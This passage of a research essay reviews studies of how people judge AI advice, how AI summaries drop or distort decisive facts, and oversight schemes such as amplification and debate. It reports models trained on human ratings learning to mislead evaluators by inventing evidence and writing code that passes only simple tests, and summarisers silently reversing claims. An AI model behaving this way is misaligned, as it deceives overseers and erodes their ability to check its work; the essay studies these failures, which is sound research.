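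Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object that the usual definition of overreliance depends on luck. If a person who is right 60% of the time follows an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, the definition still counts it as overreliance when the AI happens to be wrong. They prefer to ask whether the person followed whichever of the two was more likely to be right. That is a sensible standard for getting answers right, but a person who accepted all of the AI's advice without examining it would also meet it if the AI were reliable enough.

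### The early experiments

Early studies looked encouraging because people usually did better with explained advice than alone. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these studies did even better on its own. In one study, people identifying fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Explanations that only persuaded people to agree with the AI more often would have produced the same improvement.

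Bansal and colleagues ran a fairer test, pairing 1,626 people with an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases or a short written argument. On the beer reviews, the AI alone scored 84% and unaided people scored 82%. People shown the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, and those also shown its explanation scored 88%. Explanations written by a human expert did no better.

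The averages hid two opposite effects for the beer reviews and the logic questions. Explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could recognise the AI's mistakes there without help.

Professional training doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure from case notes and chest X-rays. Their accuracy was 73% without AI, and an ordinary model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when an image showed which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. The researchers also built deliberately biased models, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged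 80 or over. These models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without the images and by 9.1 points with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. Explanations made no clear difference to how well the combinations did. A superhuman planner would be better than people at predicting effects, so these results suggest that human review of its predictions would do more harm than good.

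### Explanations that are cheap to check

Explanations have sometimes helped people judge AI advice, most clearly in an experiment with mazes. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues gave 731 people mazes to solve across five studies, with a simulated AI that suggested which exit to take. The AI explained its suggestion by highlighting a path to that exit, and the path went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

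The highlighted path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in the largest, which were 50 squares wide. Solving a maze that size takes a long time, but checking whether a highlighted path crosses a wall takes a few seconds. People overrelied more when the researchers wrote the same path as a list of directions ("left, left, up") instead of highlighting it. Higher pay for correct answers also reduced overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people are not simply gullible, because they check the AI when checking takes little effort compared with doing the task themselves, and when a correct answer is worth the trouble.

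Fok and Weld argue more generally that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Many explanations describe how the AI reached its answer, for example by listing the facts about a defendant that most influenced a forecast of reoffending. Such a list can be accurate and still leave the judge unable to tell whether the forecast is right. Fok and Weld compared 29 tasks from earlier studies. Explanations seemed to help people and AI together outperform either alone in only five, and in all five people could use the explanation to check the answer. This pattern fits their thesis, but they classified the explanations as checkable or uncheckable after the results had been published.

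They also describe a harder maze, in which the AI must say which of three exits has the shortest route. Drawing the route to one exit doesn't show that the other two are farther away, so they predict that people would need to see the shortest route to each. Similarly, an AI could explain convincingly why the century plan would feed everyone, but the minister might still be unable to tell whether a gentler plan that kept the market towns would have fed them too.

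### Making people think first

If people accept advice because checking it takes effort, a designer could require that effort. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, tested this on 199 people who looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others saw them only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button.

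When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it in 64% of the choices made with immediate explanations and 48% of those made under the more demanding designs. People with no AI did best on these meals, finding the right ingredient 49% of the time, against 27% with the demanding designs and 8% with immediate explanations. Across all the meals, people did better with the AI than without it, because it was usually right. When it was wrong, people tended to do worse if they liked and trusted the system more, so a reviewer's satisfaction with an explanation is a poor sign that it helps them judge the advice.

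Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that accepting worse advice can even be rational. Let *P*(AI) and *P*(H) be the chances that the AI and the person are right. The person gains γ from a correct answer, loses β from a wrong one, and pays a cost λ in effort to work it out alone. Accepting the advice is worthwhile whenever

*P*(AI) ≥ *P*(H) − λ/(γ + β).

If γ and β are both 1 and λ is 0.2, someone who would be right 80% of the time should accept the advice of an AI that is right only 70% of the time. In an experiment with 180 people, Holstein and colleagues paid a bonus for correct independent answers. The bonus reduced overreliance when they offered it only on questions where the AI had low confidence, but when they offered it on every question, people pursued it at the expense of accuracy.

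High stakes make the last term smaller, but γ and β are the stakes for the person deciding, so people may not take great care over the century plan. One voter among millions has almost no effect on the result, so an hour of study may not seem worth it even when the country's future is at issue. And if the plan is superhuman, no amount of effort will bring *P*(H) close to *P*(AI) on questions about its effects.

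### Explanations from language models

The explanations in most of these experiments were highlights, scores or lists of features. Language models, by contrast, usually write fluent arguments without being asked. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such arguments help. In the study, 320 people read short profiles and predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, a 2024 model that was right about 70% of the time. A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction, and the rest also saw a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

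None of the explanations changed accuracy significantly. People followed the AI more often when they saw an explanation, but the increase over seeing the prediction alone was clearly significant only for the neutral one. The extreme version seems to have put some people off, and it slowed their decisions. When the researchers separated the cases by whether the AI was right, they found that much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions. They hadn't planned this analysis, so it needs repeating, but the result matches what Bansal and colleagues found with simpler explanations.

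A second experiment compared the effects of explanations and links to sources. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 Americans difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI, which was wrong half the time. The last column of the table shows people's average accuracy across the AI's right and wrong answers.

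| What people saw | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| All three | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong ones more than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both, but more with right answers, so they helped somewhat. Sources helped more because they also lowered agreement with wrong answers. The links led to real, mostly accurate pages, and people who opened them could compare the AI's answer with something it hadn't written. However, 189 of the 308 people opened no sources.

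Adding an explanation to a wrong answer also reduced how often people said they would ask a follow-up question, from 65% to 28%. People agreed with explanations of wrong answers 70% of the time even when the explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83% when they were consistent. The explanation about Brazil, for example, defended the wrong answer while stating that the country had about 213 million of the continent's 430 million people, which is roughly half.

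People who read the AI's case for the century plan before deciding on it might therefore ask fewer questions than if they had seen only the proposal. Sources would help with the familiar parts, such as the present cost of housing, but there would be no independent source on a kind of power storage that nobody had built.

### Reviewers who know less than the AI

Most people can judge a beer review, but Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, chose questions that their participants mostly couldn't answer, about medicine, contract law, the law of evidence and Lojban, an invented language. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Participants knew that the AI was right most of the time, but not always, so they had a reason to believe each answer before examining it.

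In the first study, 192 people questioned a language model for as long as they liked. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model's own answers were right 75% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting them. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, a setup similar to a simple debate between AIs. This made them less inclined to follow the model and more accurate when it was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall. Some people caught errors by getting the model to contradict itself, which would not work against an AI that lied competently or whose errors were consistent with each other.

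The second study gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. They saw GPT-4's answer and argument, and half of them also received its suggestions about what to look up. Those with the suggestions were right 73% of the time, those without them 74%, and GPT-4 75%. After their research, people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when they were wrong.

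This may be the most worrying result so far for someone asked to approve a superhuman plan. The freelancers were diligent and could use the whole internet, and experts knew the answers to the questions. The freelancers still did about as well as if they had always agreed with the AI, and they became more confident in its wrong answers.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment in which people talking to a language model outperformed both the model and unaided people. On its factual questions, people who continued the conversation longer were more likely to be wrong. Those who did well may have given their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. Fok and Weld count this experiment among the five successes they credit to checkable explanations, so the evidence for their thesis may be slightly weaker than it looked.

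Experts can be better at judging AI advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems. On some questions, each team agreed on an answer, then saw suggestions from two AI teammates and could change it. The teams outperformed both the people alone and the AIs alone. They rejected helpful suggestions in 3.9% of cases, more often than they gave up a right answer after seeing the AI suggestions (1.7%). Explanations that cited specific clues in the question made players 12% more likely to drop a wrong answer.

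These players had years of practice, and the questions were designed so that people and AIs would be good at different things. The players also had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. Even so, the features of an explanation that persuaded them, such as quotations, differed from those that predicted a correct answer, such as coherent reasoning.

### Learning from results

People might judge explanations better if they could find out afterwards whether the AI had been right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's analysis and found that participants were given the correct answers as they went along in only 10. When people saw explanations but not the correct answers, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by about 0.31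 standard deviations. They did better by about 0.30 when people saw both explanations and correct answers, though the uncertainty range for that figure includes zero.

This suggests that people can learn which kinds of explanation to believe. But no experiment in the set varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so the papers that provided it may also differ from the rest in other ways. Feedback also doesn't always make explanations useful. Bansal and colleagues told people after each question whether they had been right, and teams of people and AI outperformed either alone, but they did equally well without explanations. Marusich and colleagues also gave feedback, and explanations didn't improve accuracy.

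Most results of the century plan would come too late for its reviewers to learn from. Ministers could practise judging an AI's advice on hundreds of small decisions with quick results, but it is uncertain whether learning to spot its mistakes about next month's bus timetables would help them spot its mistakes about the next century.

### Explanations that win approval

Most of these experiments used explanations that were not designed to mislead. But developers commonly train language models to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. When people can't tell a right answer from a convincing wrong one, this training rewards both.

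Jiaxin Wen and colleagues measured the effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). People had three to ten minutes to judge each answer. After the training, people approved more of the models' answers, but the answers were correct no more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for questions about long texts and by 18 for programming problems. Without being asked to deceive anyone, the models had learned to pick or invent supporting evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people were likely to try. The models were small by today's standards, but the experiment supports Christiano's warning that a system trained on human judgments will learn to exploit the errors in them.

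A 2025 experiment by Valdemar Danry and colleagues, cited by Marusich and colleagues, found that deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

In the largest study of persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk with 19 language models about 707 political issues. Training the models to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions about how to argue made them up to 27% more persuasive. The models were most convincing when they packed their replies with facts and figures, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Readers who trust an argument because it is dense and seems well informed are therefore relying on qualities that persuasion training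 can produce even when it makes the claims less accurate.

### Questions without an answer key

Apart from the study of political persuasion, these experiments use tasks with a known right answer, such as a maze's exit or whether a student passes. Researchers need that answer to count overreliance. Fok and Weld borrow a distinction from research on human groups between *intellective* tasks, where one member can demonstrate the right answer and so persuade the whole group, and *judgmental* tasks, which call for moral, aesthetic or similar evaluations. A group succeeds at a judgmental task, such as deciding whether to give up the market towns, by reaching agreement, and nobody can show that it agreed on the right thing.

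In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked 767 Americans whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Participants first read advice from ChatGPT, which had argued for the sacrifice on some occasions and against it on others. Their judgments moved towards the advice they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Yet 80% said they would have given the same answer without the advice.

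This experiment and Hackenburg's show that AI arguments can change what people say about value questions, but not whether the change was for the worse. Someone who reads an argument about food shortages and then accepts the loss of the towns may have given in to clever writing, or may have noticed something that already mattered to them. An experiment that counts only changed minds would record the same result in both cases.

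A better test would measure how well people tell good advice from bad by their own standards. Researchers could ask participants in advance how they would trade cheaper food against living near relatives, then have an AI recommend some plans that fit their answers and some that conflict with them. They could then see whether explanations made participants more likely to reject the conflicting plans. This would work for trade-offs that people have already thought about. If the explanations also changed the trade-offs participants were willing to make, the researchers would have to choose whether to judge their decisions by the old answers or the new ones.

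## Can a summary keep what matters in a plan too large to read?

Suppose the full century plan is 100 million words long, about the length of the written versions of the Riemann proof. A minister who did nothing else could perhaps read it in three or four years, but the citizens who have to live with it will never read it. They will decide based on a summary, which an AI will probably write.

### What the summary has to preserve

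Most summaries aim to keep the main content, but someone making a ruling needs the facts that would change the ruling, and these may be a tiny part of the whole. Suppose the plan strips the topsoil from the old fields over its first twelve years, after which nobody can farm them again. A summary could describe every chapter accurately and still leave this out. A citizen who would accept enclosed farms only if the country could return to the old fields would then approve a plan she would otherwise have refused. The summary could safely omit nearly everything about the power grid if none of it would have changed anyone's mind.

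Tests of summaries usually don't measure whether a summary keeps what matters. *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization* (2026) scores summaries of different lengths by how well a model can answer questions about the original from the summary alone. The score covers only the questions somebody thought to write, so a summary could score well and still omit something important, such as topsoil, if nobody wrote a question about it.

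A summary has to lead people to the right ruling, and it also has to be true. *MaxIM* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that a model trained only to make its summaries predict the right answer can succeed by inventing plausible text. For example, it could get the minister to reject a bad plan by describing a famine that the plan never mentions.

### Summaries of summaries

The standard way to summarise a text that is too long to read at once is *recursive summarisation*. A model summarises the text in pieces, then joins those summaries and summarises them in turn, until one short text remains. At OpenAI, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) used versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels this way in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They wanted to help people supervise work that takes too long to check in full. The people who trained the model compared each summary only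 with the text it summarised, which might itself be a set of summaries, so they never had to read the whole book. A judgment on a whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much.

For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular new books and rated the summaries. The best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7 a little over 5% of the time, but on average they were clearly worse than summaries by people. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the individual steps, because errors from every level ended up in them. The model made some errors because it saw only one piece of the book at a time. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, and the model reported a proposal of marriage. Even moving the points where the program cut the book noticeably changed the summaries.

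The topsoil could disappear from the century plan in the same way. If each round shortens the text tenfold, getting from 100 million words to 1,000 takes five rounds:

1. An annex on soil haulage becomes: "Crews move topsoil from the closed fields indoors over twelve years. The fields cannot grow crops afterwards."
2. A summary of ten such annexes keeps: "The enclosed farms reuse topsoil from closed fields, which lowers costs."
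3. The next round keeps: "Reusing materials makes the enclosed farms cheaper than expected."
4. The next keeps: "Farming moves indoors within budget."
5. The minister reads: "Most farming moves indoors."

Each line is a fair summary of the one above it. The decisive sentence drops out in the second round, where it looks like a detail about haulage, and nobody could notice the loss by checking later rounds against their inputs, because those inputs no longer contain it. If a fact has an 80% chance of surviving each round, independently of the others, it has a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance of surviving all five. Even if the chance is 95% per round, the chance that ten such facts all reach the minister is about 8%.

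A decisive fact may also be spread across so many pieces that no single one shows it. Wu and colleagues give the example of a novel in which love or resentment builds slowly through details too minor for a chapter summary. In the century plan, 300 chapters on 300 market towns might each mention that one clinic or bus route will close. Each chapter's summary could reasonably omit the closure, and the minister would never learn that old people will be unable to stay in any of the towns.

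Today's models can read a whole novel at once, so they need fewer rounds, but a plan of this size would still be more than a hundred times longer than the largest of them can take in. One alternative is to add notes without rewriting the earlier ones. *ConCise* (2026) argues from information theory that each rewrite can only lose details from the early rounds, and that leaving the notes unchanged avoids this build-up of losses. But the notes grow with the text, and notes on 100 million words would soon be too long to read as well.

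*DTCRS* (2026) found that recursive summaries improved a model's answers to questions that draw on many parts of a document. The summaries didn't help, and sometimes made answers worse, when the answer was in one passage or was a plain yes or no, as it would be for "Can we ever farm the old fields again?"

### Faults in current summaries

Tests on long documents suggest that leaving things out is now a bigger problem than making things up. *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) tested how well 12 models from 2025 summarised the files of 100 American civil-rights cases, the longest around 512,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). It compared their summaries with ones by legal experts, using a checklist of 26 kinds of information. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 67% for the accuracy of what it included but only 55% for how much of the experts' information it covered, even though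 its instructions defined every item on the checklist.

The models nearly always gave the filing date correctly. They did worst on rare items such as settlement terms, which appeared in only 8 of the 100 cases, usually near the end of the file. The settlement is often what a reader most wants to know about a lawsuit, so this weakness resembles the topsoil problem.

Medical summaries have similar gaps. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a program that looks for important facts missing from AI summaries of hospital stays. Across 25 admissions, the program found an average of 5.6 omissions per summary that at least one of two doctors judged clinically meaningful.

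Readers may not notice what an AI summary leaves out or gets wrong, because it reads well. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on very long documents, science news, European laws and other material. Raters who didn't know who wrote each summary ranked the human one above any given model's 66 to 90% of the time. They rated the human summaries as more informative and faithful, but GPT's and Claude's as more coherent. Newer models may have closed some of this gap.

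A summary can also claim too much. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original papers and abstracts. One trial had found that a weekly diabetes drug controlled young people's blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. A model wrote that the drug was "an effective and safe treatment option". The three worst models broadened conclusions in 26 to 73% of cases, and the odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in expert ones. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad claim. Summaries by the Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals in how often they made broad claims. The study also counted a change from "was" to "is" as broadening. That change is often harmless, but it might not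 be in the century plan if "crop disease stayed below 2% in the trial district" became "enclosed farms control crop disease".

Models may also alter claims that they have learned to treat as false. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents for *Emergent Unfaithfulness*. The documents in each pair were identical except that one stated a claim the models treat as true and the other stated a conflicting claim. Every model summarised the second kind less faithfully, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Some refused or added a visible disclaimer, but others softened the claim or reported its opposite without saying so. Larger models tended to do worse, and instructions to stay faithful did not solve the problem. The models were mostly faithful on political and moral subjects, where they had not learned to treat one position as firmly true. The danger for the century plan is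 therefore greatest where a plant scientist's dissenting report contradicts what the summarising model treats as settled fact.

### True summaries that settle the answer

The wording of a summary can decide the ruling even when the summary is accurate and complete. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 doctors to imagine they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. Some read that of 100 people who have surgery, 90 live through it, 68 are alive after a year and 34 are alive after five years. Others read the same outcomes as deaths: 10 die during or just after surgery, 32 by the end of the first year and 66 by the end of five. With radiation, nobody dies during treatment, but only 22 of 100 patients are alive after five years.

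In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman (1986) report that 18% of people chose radiation over surgery when they read how many patients survived, and 44% did when they read how many died. The effect was no smaller among experienced doctors than among patients, so expertise doesn't seem to protect people from it.

Misunderstanding may explain part of the effect. Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, repeated the experiment with Italian students and found an even larger difference. But some students who read the death figures had added the running totals of 10, 32 and 66 to get 108 deaths out of 100 patients. When the researchers wrote the later figures as "22 more" and "34 more", the difference almost vanished.

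| Who chose, and from what text | Chose surgery, survivors counted | Chose surgery, deaths counted |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment (Tversky and Kahneman) | 82% | 56% |
| 150 students, original text (Macchi and Zulato) | 81.3% | 20.0% |
| 90 students, original text (Macchi and Zulato) | 64.4% | 22.2% |
| 90 students, clearer numbers (Macchi and Zulato) | 73.3% | 71.1% |

This is encouraging, because a writer can fix confusing numbers. But confusion doesn't explain every *framing effect*, where equivalent descriptions lead to different choices. In another well-known problem about a disease outbreak, people tend to avoid a gamble when the text counts lives saved and accept it when the text counts lives lost. FORRT's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, an entry in a database of repeated experiments, lists four replications of that study, all successful.

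A summary can also change choices by separating decisions whose results combine. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices about money at the same time. Most chose a sure gain of $240 in the first and a 75% chance of losing $1,000, rather than a sure loss of $750, in the second. Together, these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected would have given the same chances of winning $250 and losing $750, which is better either way. Everyone chose the better pair when shown the combined results, but only 3% did when shown the choices separately.

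The minister's summary could say that a third of the population will move to new cities, or that two-thirds will stay where they are. Even giving both versions may not be neutral. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who saw both survival and death rates chose surgery more often than people who saw only death rates. A government could at least measure the problem by giving different wordings to randomly chosen groups of citizens. If a majority approves the plan under one wording and rejects it under another, whoever chooses the wording decides the outcome.

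### Ways to check a summary

**Opposed advisers.** One adviser could write a summary for the plan and another a summary against it. The opponent would have good reason to find the topsoil annex and put it on the first page, and would reword any figure that made the plan look good. Neither summary can include a fact that both advisers missed, and they are more likely to miss the same facts if they are copies of the same model or work from the same intermediate summaries. The method also fails when a fact helps neither side, such as the fire record of a battery that the plan and its main rival both use. Readers may also be unable to tell which adviser is right. In the experiment described earlier, AI arguments for both answers made people more sceptical but not significantly more accurate.

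*TreeReader* (2025), a tool for reading academic papers, links each point in a layered summary to the original passage. Readers can use these links to catch claims the source doesn't support, but only if they open them, and most participants in the experiment on AI answers and sources did not. Facts the summary leaves out have no links. To learn about the missing topsoil, a citizen would have to ask whether the country could return to its old fields, and the system would have to search the plan itself for the answer, rather than the summary.

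A standard list of questions would help people who don't know what to ask. Dou and colleagues had models go through each case piece by piece and fill in a checklist. This recovered 28 percentage points more of the experts' information than the leading models' summaries had, though wrong entries from early pieces tended to stay in. However, 78% of the experts' summaries contained facts that didn't fit anywhere on the checklist.

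Citizens can test a summary with random spot checks, provided the planner does not choose the sample. Suppose they divide the plan into 100,000 passages of 1,000 words, draw 300 at random and compare each with the summary. If the summariser has presented guesses as certainties in 1% of the passages, they have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of these. If the topsoil is mentioned in only one passage, their chance of drawing it is 0.3%. Spot checks can therefore catch a careless or slanted summariser but will almost always miss one rare fact. Drawing more passages from the chapters on irreversible steps would improve the odds, but only for dangers that somebody had foreseen.

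The summariser could also list the omitted facts that came closest to mattering. One way to check whether a summary omits a fact is to change that fact in the source and see whether the existing summary becomes a less likely summary of it. This requires someone to name the fact first. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) tried this in *COVERAGE-TRACE* on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, in which one summary of each pair contained a certain fact and the other did not. Given one summary of each kind, their score would identify the one with the omission 76 to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After they allowed for the effect of rewording, a simpler version of the score achieved only 59 to 62%.

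The program in *OmitEHR* does not need anyone to name the fact, because it learned what matters from thousands of summaries that doctors had written. Nobody has written summaries of earlier century plans that could be used to train a program on what citizens would want to know. Without them, a program would have to guess how to rank millions of omitted facts, and it might place the topsoil four-thousandth, below the cost of the haulage.

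## Can a question too hard for one person be split into parts people can judge?

A summary of the century plan short enough for one person to read may leave out the topsoil. Splitting keeps all of the plan's detail and gives people small pieces to judge. Since 2018, AI safety researchers have studied two ways of doing this, amplification and debate, mainly as methods for training AI on tasks that nobody can assess as a whole.

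### Amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed *iterated amplification*, in which a person answers a hard question by putting smaller ones to AI assistants. It works like this:

1. The person asks several copies of an assistant smaller questions that would help with the hard one.
2. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
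3. Developers train the assistant to give that combined answer on its own.
4. The person uses the improved assistant for harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

At first the assistant is untrained and the person does all the work. After many cycles, it should approximate an enormous team of people who each handle one small piece of the question. If everyone splits their question into ten, five levels of splitting produce 100,000 small questions.

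Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. The person asks which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. Whoever takes the question about usefulness then asks which groups of passengers each design would serve badly. Combining the answers requires value judgments, such as how much risk to accept, and the hope is that the assistant also learns these from the person. But one of the small questions, how much "we" care about the present compared with the future, is itself a value question, and in a well-trained system an assistant would answer it. Amplification therefore doesn't guarantee that value questions reach people, unless somebody marks them for referral.

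The paper's experiments used five computing puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a network, with a hand-written program in place of the person. The assistant learned to solve them, but Christiano and colleagues say that this is not evidence about whether people can split up real tasks. The nonprofit Ought studied that question under the name *factored cognition*, which *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) defines as dividing a difficult task into subtasks that a person can solve in a manageable time. In one of Ought's experiments, programmers each worked on a problem for ten minutes, then left their code and notes for a stranger to continue. These trials were exploratory and did not settle how far splitting can go. OpenAI's book summaries, in which errors built up, were a larger test of a similar idea.

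### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method in which two AIs answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A person judges which AI said the most useful true things. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. For example, if the question is where to go on holiday, one AI might say Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge then has to settle only the passport question, rather than compare everything about the two places. The method relies on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

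Debate could in theory settle questions far beyond the judge's own abilities. Suppose an AI states how many prime numbers there are below a quadrillion, which no judge could count. It must also state how many are in the lower and upper halves of that range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to the total. If they do but the total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too. The opponent picks a wrong half, and the AI splits it the same way. After about fifty halvings they disagree about a single number, and the judge needs only a short test to see whether it is prime.

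Irving and colleagues connect this to a result in complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. A judge with limited time who only checks proposed answers can handle the problems in a class called NP, while a judge with the same limits who watches a debate can handle everything in a class called PSPACE. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and argue perfectly, and that the judge makes no mistake about the final step. Irving and colleagues call it only an analogy, and they admit that someone could believe debate works for telling cats from dogs in pictures and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions.

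### Tests with human judges

Early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. People chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, against 60% without one. But a hidden story is an easier test than a gap in ability, because the debaters can quote from the story. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tested debate on tasks where nothing was hidden, with weaker language models as judges. According to a review of this research in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debate on those tasks did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

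Newer studies test people who start with mistaken beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after talking to a single AI adviser. The improvement was largest (15.2%) for people who already held mainstream beliefs, although people with sceptical beliefs presumably had more mistakes to correct.

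Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technical subjects, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief about their subject. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, while hearing from a single adviser instead made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time, and debate brought people only slightly above that. Groups did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3% when the researchers combined several people's answers and gave confident judges more weight. Letting the judges discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

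Reviewing plans at these accuracies would be a rather weak check. Suppose 5% of plans were bad and a reviewer judged 57.6% of the good plans and the same share of the bad ones correctly. About 3.7% of the approved plans would still be bad, and the reviewer would have blocked 42% of the good ones. At the accuracy of the weighted votes, about 2.7% of the approved plans would be bad.

Debaters can also win by style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known bias, for instance by adding jargon, padding or logical fallacies. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether it accused the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers kept only rewrites that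 swayed at least one AI judge, so a typical rewrite would probably have less effect. But an AI trained to win debates would also look for the rewrites that sway judges.

Nearly all of this research uses questions with a known answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro et al., 2025) used subjective questions, so it couldn't measure how often the judges were right. It also cites a finding that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. An AI may well be better at this when the question is how crop disease will spread, but it is unclear what being better would mean when the question is whether the market towns are worth keeping.

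### Flaws that neither side can find

Real debaters, unlike perfect ones, may fail to find the false step in a bad argument. Barnes and Christiano describe tests in *Debate update* in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. They found rules to counter several dishonest tactics, such as shifting between two meanings of a word, but none to counter an *obfuscated argument*. This is a long argument with a few false steps, made by someone who doesn't know which steps are false. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but can't find the false steps either.

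Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test proves that it is not prime, but nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater picks some number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor up to *X* and none above *X*. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could always identify a false one could factor the number.

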